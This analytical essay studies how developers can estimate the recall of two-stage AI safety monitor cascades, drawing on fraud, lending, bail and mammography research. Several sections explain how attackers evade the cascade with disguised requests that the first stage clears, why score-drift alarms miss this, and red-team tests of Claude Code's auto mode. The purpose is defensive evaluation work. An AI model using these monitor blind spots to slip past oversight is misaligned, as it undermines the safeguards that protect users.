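### Alerts and feedback

The classifier determines which payments investigators check, and their findings help train its next version. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this the alert-feedback interaction. If nobody checks or disputes a payment within a set time, the company labels it genuine, so a fraud that the cardholder overlooks enters the training data with the wrong label.

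The study examined the effect on about 77 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. It assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. The table shows the results for 2014–2015.

| Training data | Precision of alerts | AUROC, all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' findings only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 0.94 |
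| Both, pooled | 61% | 0.91 |
| Both, in separate classifiers with averaged scores | 77% | 0.94 |
| All recent payments, with no delay (hypothetical) | 63% | 0.96 |

The classifier trained only on investigators' findings was the worst at ranking payments in general, but its alerts were more precise than those of a classifier trained with complete and immediate labels. Part of this advantage may come from its longer training period, 15 days instead of 7. The result still suggests that a second-stage monitor can benefit from training on escalated items, though this could make it worse at screening all traffic.

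The usual correction for a selected training set weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the investigators' findings, precision fell from 73% to 68% in the 2014–2015 data and to 59% in the 2013 data. They explain that the payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be selected, so they received the lowest weights. The weighted version also used a different type of random forest, which may account for some of the loss. The correction worked when they selected payments at random from those above €500.

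### What lenders infer about rejected applicants

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Estimating those outcomes is called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports rare direct evidence from a lender in Spain that approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way. If the lender normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, the range the paper gives for its past policies, these figures imply that 73% to 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted.

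Without the random approvals, the lender's records would have been the same whether rejected applicants had a default rate of 39% or 84%. Any method that estimates the rate from those records alone therefore needs an assumption. One common method labels rejected applicants with the predictions of a model trained on accepted ones. Another, called parceling, assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with similar scores, by an amount the analyst chooses. Both methods add rows to the training data without adding any observed outcomes.

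A lender's decisions sometimes depend on information it did not record, such as a loan officer's reason for overruling a score. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that reject inference then depends entirely on expert judgement, and that nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

One possible solution is a shadow variable, a recorded trait that predicts repayment but has no influence of its own on the lender's decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a German bank study he had co-written, which used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable. This trait barely predicted repayment. The data were consistent with good applicants' odds of acceptance being anywhere from roughly 1.6 to 630,000 times those of bad applicants. Bücker also proves that if a lender's score makes the best use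 of the recorded traits to predict default, a trait that would have improved the score cannot be a valid shadow variable. An exception is a trait that matters only in a form the scoring formula can't represent.

Developers of cascades have one advantage over lenders because they know exactly why stage one escalated each item and can record its score. But under a fixed threshold, reviewers label no items that score below it, so developers have to extrapolate from the items above the threshold to estimate how many attacks are below it.

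Kozodoi and colleagues found that reject inference improved scoring models only modestly, and that correcting how the models are evaluated was more promising. Their method draws a random label for each rejected applicant from an estimated default probability, then averages a model's performance over many draws. For a cascade, the estimate would depend heavily on the assumed probabilities. In the traffic example, assuming one attack per 47,500 cleared exchanges gives the correct 20.6 missed attacks, but assuming one per 10,000 gives 98.

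### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Its method, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants, and one releases 90 of every 100 while the other releases 80. To compare an algorithm with the stricter judge, a researcher takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest. The researcher can then compare how often the remaining 80 failed to appear with how often the stricter judge's 80 did, because everyone in both groups was released and the court knows whether they appeared.

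*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime.

A developer can create the equivalent of a lenient judge by lowering the stage-one threshold for a random part of the traffic. In the earlier traffic example, the more lenient first stage escalates 6.6% of exchanges instead of 2.2%, and these include about half of the 20.6 attacks that the original stage clears. If the developer labeled everything the lenient stage escalates, they could evaluate any stricter threshold.

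*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains which comparisons are possible without such an experiment. If an AI system would reject a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record shows which decision was right, but a loan that the officer rejected has no repayment record. The uncertainty about the system's performance is therefore proportional to the share of loans that the officer rejected and the system would approve. Similarly, labels from an existing cascade can be used to evaluate a first stage that would escalate a subset of the exchanges already escalated, but not one that would escalate others.

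Two live systems are easier to compare if cases are assigned to them at random. D'Amour describes a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that the difference between the systems' error rates can then be calculated exactly, apart from sampling error. This is because both systems receive the same number of bad risks on average, so the one that catches six more also misses six fewer. But when attacks are as rare as in the traffic example, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12 catches between two cascades that each screened a million exchanges.

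### Letting some blocked payments through

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how the payments company Stripe obtained outcomes for payments it would normally block. In the simplest version, the company lets through a random 5% of these payments and waits to see which are fraudulent. Each one let through counts as 20, because it represents 20 that the model would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented numbers for a model that blocks payments scoring above 50.

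| Score | Payments | Allowed | Frauds observed | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model's estimated recall is 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights it would appear to be 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%. In general, if pᵢ is the probability that the company allows payment i,

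estimated frauds = sum of 1/pᵢ over the observed frauds.

This method, called inverse probability weighting, needs no assumption about how blocked payments differ from allowed ones, because the company sets the probabilities itself. It does require every payment to have some chance of going through. The company can then use the same records to test other thresholds and new models, and to train the next model on them, weighted the same way.

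The estimate of 80,000 is precise here because the sample contains 4,000 frauds, which gives a standard error of about 1,200. But the company had to let those 4,000 frauds happen. Manapat therefore recommends letting more payments through near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the highest scores.

This reduces losses but can make the estimate unstable. If the company allows one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100, each one that goes through has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's early estimates, calculated over the previous 90 days, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period.

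The calculation also assumes the events are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to allow or block each payment session as a whole. Users of AI systems also repeat and reword blocked requests, so a developer who samples traffic should treat all of a user's related attempts as one unit.

### Shadow scoring cleared traffic

Releasing dangerous output to learn its label would be unacceptable and is usually unnecessary. A payment counts as fraudulent only if someone disputes it, whereas a reviewer can often judge an exchange from its text, even if the user never received the answer. If the system stopped a request before the model answered, the developer can generate the answer privately.

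Under an escalation rule, most of the missing labels are for exchanges that stage one cleared. Those users already have their answers, so examining the exchanges afterwards adds no danger from the output. It does take computation and reviewers' time, and it exposes more private conversations to reviewers. The developer can choose which exchanges to examine by shadow-scoring the cleared traffic with stage two.

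In the traffic example, stage two would flag 1,383 of the cleared exchanges, but only 12.6 of those would be attacks. If the developer treated every stage-two flag as an attack, stage one would appear to have escalated only 681 of 2,064 attacks, a recall of 33%.

Suppose reviewers then correctly labelled all the flagged exchanges. The developer would know of 83.4 attacks, of which the cascade caught 70.8, an apparent recall of 85%. The true recall is 71%, because stage two also fails to recognize 16.6 attacks, 8.0 among the cleared exchanges and 8.6 among the escalated ones. The 85% is still useful as stage one's recall on the attacks that stage two would flag, since it shows what share of those attacks the cascade misses by not running stage two on every exchange.

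Permanently running stage two on all cleared traffic would eliminate the cascade's savings. Even a 1% random sample would add 9,781 evaluations to the usual 21,878, an increase of 45%. The sample would reveal about one missed attack for every eight million exchanges on the service.

### How many exchanges reviewers must read

To find attacks that both monitors miss, reviewers have to read exchanges that neither monitor flagged. The simplest way is to randomly sample the exchanges that stage one cleared. Those 978,122 exchanges contain 20.6 attacks, so a sample of 10,000 contains 0.2 on average, and about 81% of such samples contain none.

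The estimate from such a sample is correct on average but never close to the truth. Suppose the developer already knows about the 8.6 attacks that stage two misses among escalated exchanges. If the sample contains no attack, the cascade's estimated recall is 89%. If it contains one, that attack counts as 98 attacks, and the estimate falls to 40%.

A random sample with no attacks still gives an upper bound on how common they are. If a share p of exchanges are attacks, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np is about 3. So after n exchanges with no attack, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 10,000 exchanges the bound is 0.03%, or about 293 missed attacks in the cleared traffic, so the cascade's recall could be as low as 19%.

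The rule assumes that reviewers recognize every attack they read. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles. A sample of 142,000 with no attacks would lower the limit to 20.6 missed attacks, but a sample that large would contain three attacks on average.

Reviewers can find more attacks by concentrating on exchanges that scored just below the stage-one threshold. If half of the missed attacks are in the top 2% of cleared scores, reading every exchange in that range (about 19,600) would reveal about ten attacks. The next table compares the methods.

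| Method | Extra stage-two evaluations | Exchanges read | Missed attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| Top 2% of stage-one scores | 0 | 19,562 | 10.3 |
| Shadow scoring, then reading the flags | 978,122 | 1,383 | 12.6 |

The benefit depends on how close the missed attacks are to the threshold. With the lenient first stage described above, half of the missed attacks are in the top 4.5% of cleared scores, so reviewers would have to read about 44,200 exchanges to find ten of them. If an attacker gets stage one to give a harmful request a very low score, that request will not appear in either group.

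Finding attacks and estimating their number require different samples. Suppose reviewers can read 30,000 cleared exchanges, and half of the missed attacks are in the top 2%. If they read all of the top 2% and spend the remaining 10,400 reviews on a random sample of the rest, the standard error of the estimated total is about 31 attacks. If they instead choose all 30,000 at random from the cleared traffic, the standard error is about 26. Reading the top group in full removes the uncertainty there but leaves too few reviews for the rest.

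When attacks are rare, the standard error is smallest if the chance of reading an exchange is proportional to the square root of the attack rate in its group. The attack rate is 49 times as high in the top 2% as in the rest, so reviewers should sample the top 2% at seven times the rate they use for the rest. This lowers the standard error only to about 20, nearly as large as the estimated total of 20.6 attacks. With 100 times as much traffic and 100 times as many reviews, the standard error would be about a tenth of the total number of attacks.

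Reading the top 2% gives a firm upper limit on recall. Once reviewers have found ten missed attacks there, and 8.6 among the escalated exchanges, the cascade's recall on this traffic is at most 79%. Reviewers can find out how much lower it is only by sampling the remaining exchanges.

### Planted attacks and red-team data

Developers can avoid the search by planting attacks in the traffic, as Apollo Research did in its test of Claude Code. They then know the label of every planted attack, including those that both stages clear. With 1,000 planted attacks and a recall of 71%, the standard error of the recall estimate is only 1.4 percentage points.

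However, the developers also choose the mix of planted attacks. The cascade in the traffic example catches 98% of blatant attacks and 30% of disguised ones, so its measured recall would be 91% if a tenth of the planted attacks were disguised and 37% if nine tenths were. Planted attacks also have to resemble real ones in every respect that affects the monitors, including their length and the conversation around them.

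Red-team attacks are often more inventive, but testers select them too. Testers rewarded only for breaking the safeguards will concentrate on weaknesses in the current system and have little reason to submit ordinary attacks. If the developer keeps only the successful attempts, recall on that set can fall far below recall on live traffic. But a set collected against an older system may contain few attacks designed to defeat the new first stage, so recall on it may be higher than on live traffic.

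Planted attacks can also help estimate how many live attacks the cascade misses, through another form of inverse weighting. In the traffic example, the cascade catches 58.8 blatant attacks and 12 disguised ones. If planted attacks show that it catches 98% of blatant attacks and 30% of disguised ones, the estimated total is 58.8/0.98 + 12/0.30 = 100, which matches the true total.

Stripe set its own selection probabilities, but here the developer has to assume that planted attacks are as hard to catch as live ones. If the planted disguised attacks were easier to catch than live ones and the cascade caught 60% of them, the estimated total would be 80 and the estimated recall 88%. If the cascade never catches a certain kind of attack, there are no caught examples to weight, so the estimated total leaves that kind out.

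## What moves after the thresholds are set

Measuring a cascade's recall shows how it performed against one set of attacks, with one version of each monitor and one group of reviewers. Attackers then drop the approaches that fail, developers update the monitors and the guarded model, and reviewers adjust their standards to the items they receive. Any of these changes can affect which items pass from one stage to the next, even if the thresholds stay the same.

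### Attackers choose the case mix

Under an escalation rule, stage one limits the cascade's recall, and attackers can exploit that limit. A test on a fixed collection of attacks measures an average over the kinds in the collection. If stage one flags a share aₖ of kind k, stage two flags a share bₖ, and their errors are unrelated within each kind, then

recall = w₁a₁b₁ + w₂a₂b₂ + …

The developer chooses the weights w when assembling the collection, but after deployment they depend on which kinds of attack the attackers use. If every attacker settles on the kind that works best, recall falls to the smallest of the products aₖbₖ, as the next table shows for the traffic example.

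| End-to-end recall | Original mix of attacks | Disguised attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Stage two alone | 83% | 60% |
| Escalation | 71% | 30% |
| Blocking | 85% | 62% |
| Three-way | 72% | 32% |

Under an escalation rule, putting stage one in front of stage two lowers recall by 12 points on the original mix and by 30 points on disguised attacks. Under a blocking rule, adding stage one cannot lower recall.

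If attackers whose blatant requests were caught by the escalation cascade all return with disguised ones, recall falls from 71% to 31%, although neither monitor has changed. Total flags fall only from 681 to 641, because most were false alarms. Reviewers would confirm 31 attacks instead of 71, which a developer could easily mistake for a decline in attacks.

Attackers might also find a kind of request that stage one always clears. If half of them switched to it and the rest didn't change, the cascade's recall would halve to 35%, but stage two would still catch 89% of the attacks it received. Improving stage two wouldn't help catch the new kind, because those requests would never reach it.

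Cunningham and colleagues similarly warned that even a slightly weaker first stage in their early probe cascade could give attackers a significant advantage if it was easier to defeat than the second. The red-teamers who produced their test attacks had been working against other models and had no knowledge of the probes or access to them.

Leong provides some evidence of what an escalation rule can miss. One test used 50 attacks that had been tuned against DeBERTa, a small classifier, and had received a safe verdict from it. None of them changed the verdict of Llama Guard 3, a much larger classifier, from unsafe to safe. If DeBERTa had been the first stage of an escalation cascade, it would have escalated none of the 50 to Llama Guard. In a related test, comparing the two classifiers' scores exposed 37 of 49 such attacks, but the comparison requires running the larger classifier on items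 that the smaller one has cleared. The comparison is also less reliable against attackers who have access to both classifiers. In a test with two versions of the same classifier, such an attacker defeated both on 6 of 13 prompts.

Developers can respond by looking for weaknesses before attackers do. After Apollo Research found weaknesses in Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. More information can reduce misses without the extra false alarms that a lower threshold would bring. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Apollo tested both versions on the same attacks, so the result does not show how the new version would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

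A second outside test is weaker evidence about the monitor than it appears, because the models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, leaving very few for it to stop. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, and attacks adapted to the newer ones might get past them more often, giving the monitor more to stop.

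### Updates change the next stage's inputs

An update to stage one changes what stage two receives, even if stage two stays the same. Suppose a new first stage in the traffic example escalates 30% of sensitive harmless exchanges instead of 60%, and is otherwise the same as the old one. Stage two's false positive rate on escalated items falls from 2.8% to 2.0%, and the chance that a flag is correct rises from 10.4% to 18.6%. The update is a clear improvement, but any probabilities the developer fitted to the old stream are now too low.

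*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of a program that scores screening mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For cancers found between screening rounds, the newer version gave the top score to 44.5% and the older one to 45.0%. If a clinic gave top-scoring scans an extra reading, installing the update would therefore change its radiologists' caseload. The newer version improved only on cancers that screening had already found, so a test using only those would have wrongly suggested a general improvement.

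Retraining can make a cascade's blind spots worse. Suppose the developer trains a new first stage on the cascade's own records, counting an exchange as an attack only if reviewers confirmed it. Of the 40 disguised attacks in the traffic example, the records label 12 as attacks and 28 as harmless. For requests of this kind, the new monitor would learn to estimate the probability of attack at 30% of its true value. It would then escalate fewer of them, leaving even fewer confirmed attacks for training the next version.

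If reviewers labelled everything that stage one escalated, they would correct 8 of the 28 wrong labels. The other 20 belong to exchanges that stage one cleared, which reviewers can reach only through shadow scoring or random sampling. In the fraud study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, training only on investigators' findings caused a similar narrowing.

### What an alarm on scores can show

True labels arrive slowly, so developers may watch for changes in a monitor's scores instead. Leong tested an alarm of this type on four safety classifiers. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

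D is the largest gap, over all values x, between the share of recent scores at or below x and the share of reference scores at or below x.

The alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold set on unchanged streams. Leong ran 800 trials, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 examples of a new type, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 86.8% of trials, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took an average of about 40 prompts to go off after the change. The other trials failed because the alarm went off too early or also went off on the unchanged stream, not because it missed the change.

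The changes in these trials were far larger than most attacks on a live service would cause, because the new examples were mostly harmful and completely replaced the harmless prompts. If a share m of recent items comes from a new source, the underlying distance cannot exceed m. In Leong's tests on DeBERTa, the alarm threshold was 0.187 or 0.292, depending on the size of the reference sample. This helps explain why, in a simulation where new items arrived at a constant low rate, the alarm reached 80% detection only when they made up at least a fifth of the stream.

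Attacks make up 0.36% of escalated items in the traffic example, and a tenfold increase in attacks would raise this only to 3.5%. Methods that add up small deviations over a longer period detected a 4% attack share in the simulation after about 930 prompts. But on more varied traffic, two runs of one such method gave conflicting results, and the false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run.

The original alarm also produced more false alarms on varied traffic. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the increase, even though Leong had removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe.

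An automatic response to an alarm can also fail. As described earlier, reweighting had no effect for three of the four classifiers, but the program produced no error. The effective sample size, a common check on such weights, was at its maximum of 300, which would normally be reassuring.

Even a correct alarm shows only that the distribution of scores has changed. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the scores with true labels. For example, a surge of harmless biology questions before an exam could set off the alarm even if the monitor judges each kind of question as well as before.

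Accuracy can also collapse without triggering an alarm. Leong inserted 22 attacks that had defeated DeBERTa into a stream of prompts. Most of them scored about 0.01, like ordinary safe prompts, and an alarm on DeBERTa's scores detected them in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard scored most of the same attacks as unsafe, but there were so few that an alarm on its scores detected them in only 14 of 40 runs. In the traffic example, recall falls from 71% to 31% when attackers switch to disguised requests, but a developer might notice little because the number of escalated exchanges falls only from 21,878 to 21,850.

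Mitra and colleagues studied an image cascade in which a small model passes uncertain images to a large one. Their results show why a change in routing needs further investigation. On a task with ten categories, mild noise left the large model at 84% accuracy and the small one at 67%. But the small model's confidence now predicted its errors poorly, and the cascade lost about 19 points of accuracy that better routing could have recovered. On a task with 100 categories, severe noise reduced both models to below 10%, so better routing would not have helped.

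A third failure looked like stability because the cascade's answers changed less often from one frame to the next as images from the harder task gradually degraded. These changes fell by as much as 76% for simulated weather, while accuracy fell from 74% to between 51% and 59%. Gradual degradation also made the small model send fewer images to the second model, so the cascade relied more on its weaker part. In a safety cascade, steady verdicts and a falling escalation rate could likewise be mistaken for signs that it was working well. Running both models on a labelled random sample would show whether the routing, the second model or both had failed.

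### Reviewers adjust their own thresholds

A person reviewing escalated items also has a threshold, and it can shift with how often attacks appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. In a later experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays, and misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so training does not remove it.

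*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a standardized difference of 1.80), but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

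The effect is like raising a monitor's threshold. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless items. If the reviewer's impressions follow normal distributions, raising the threshold by 0.7 standard deviations lowers these rates to 72% and 2%. The reviewer is no worse at telling attacks from harmless items, but misses nearly three times as many attacks.

An escalation rule partly counteracts this by making attacks less rare among the exchanges reviewers read. In the traffic example, attacks make up one in 10,000 of all exchanges but about one in ten of stage two's flags. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found across millions of searches that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points. The benefit shrinks if attackers learn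 to avoid the monitors. After the switch to disguised requests, attacks make up only 4.8% of flags, and reviewers may become less inclined to report them.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and with unethical research proposals. Neither warning participants that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to stay consistent prevented the effect.

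Feedback explains much of the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants who were told after each dot whether they were right became less likely to call a dot of a given color blue, while those without this feedback became more likely to. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that more of their errors are false alarms, while people without it notice only that they are answering "blue" less often, and compensate.

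People who review AI traffic usually get little feedback, because nobody knows the right answer for most exchanges. Caruso and colleagues describe recent studies of cancerous blood cells and road hazards in which withholding feedback removed the bias against reporting rare targets but did not reliably produce the opposite bias. It is therefore uncertain whether these reviewers' concept of harm would widen or narrow.

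A drift in either direction would affect the labels that developers use to measure and retrain monitors. Suppose attacks in the traffic example fell by four fifths, so that stage two flagged 14 attacks instead of 71. If reviewers widened their concept of an attack and mislabelled 5% of the 610 false alarms as attacks, they would report 45 attacks, and the developer would think attacks had fallen by only about a third.

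### A trial with radiologists

The best test of using software to sort cases for human readers is Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, two read those with high scores, and they could use the software's findings as support.

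With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the reading workload fell by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False positives did not rise significantly. Cancers that appear between screenings are a further check because they include some that the readers missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the rate of these cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, though the trial was designed to show only that it was no worse.

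The sorting gave readers two streams of scans with very different cancer rates. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. If the software gave its top score to 87.1% of detected cancers, as the same version did in the comparison above, about one in 18 top-scoring scans contained a detected cancer, compared with one in 1,100 of the rest. This difference may have led readers to search the top-scoring scans more carefully. We cannot tell from the trial how much this mattered, because readers also had the software's support and the top-scoring scans had two readers.

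Unlike an escalation rule, MASAI had at least one radiologist read every scan, so a cancer with a low score still had one reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal closer to escalation, in which AI reads every scan first and radiologists read only the high-risk ones. In a retrospective analysis of 30,724 examinations, this approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Existing records cannot show how radiologists would behave once most of the normal scans were removed.

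### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Reviewing an AI agent's actions may be even more monotonous. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands overall. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier caught 89% regardless of session length.

Fatigue could explain the decline, since testers who reached the command late had been working longer. The rarity of dangerous commands could explain it equally well. Each session contained only one, so a tester who reached it after 50 prompts had seen only routine prompts until then. Time spent working and the run of harmless prompts grew together, so the published results cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by varying the number of dangerous commands in sessions of the same length, or by giving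 some testers a break before the command appeared.

Attention may also be a factor. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Both fatigue and rarity could make attention wander. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected harmless prompts, which would help to distinguish a loss of attention from a higher threshold. If that rate had stayed the same while the catch rate fell, testers would have become worse at telling the commands apart.

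The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic notes that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex. But that rate alone does not show carelessness, because a careful user would approve even more if fewer than 3% of prompts deserved rejection. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans. They may read plans more closely, but plans may also need changes more often.

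After auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Because these prompts come from sessions with repeated blocks, they probably involve dangerous actions more often than ordinary prompts do. Neither the 97% approval rate nor the testers' 13.6% catch rate measures how well people judge these prompts.

Planting known attacks among a reviewer's items might counteract the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets during the long stretches that followed, when targets were rare. A developer could also use the planted attacks to measure the reviewer's recall. But if planting them makes the reviewer more alert, the measured recall will be higher than the reviewer's recall when the developer plants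 none.
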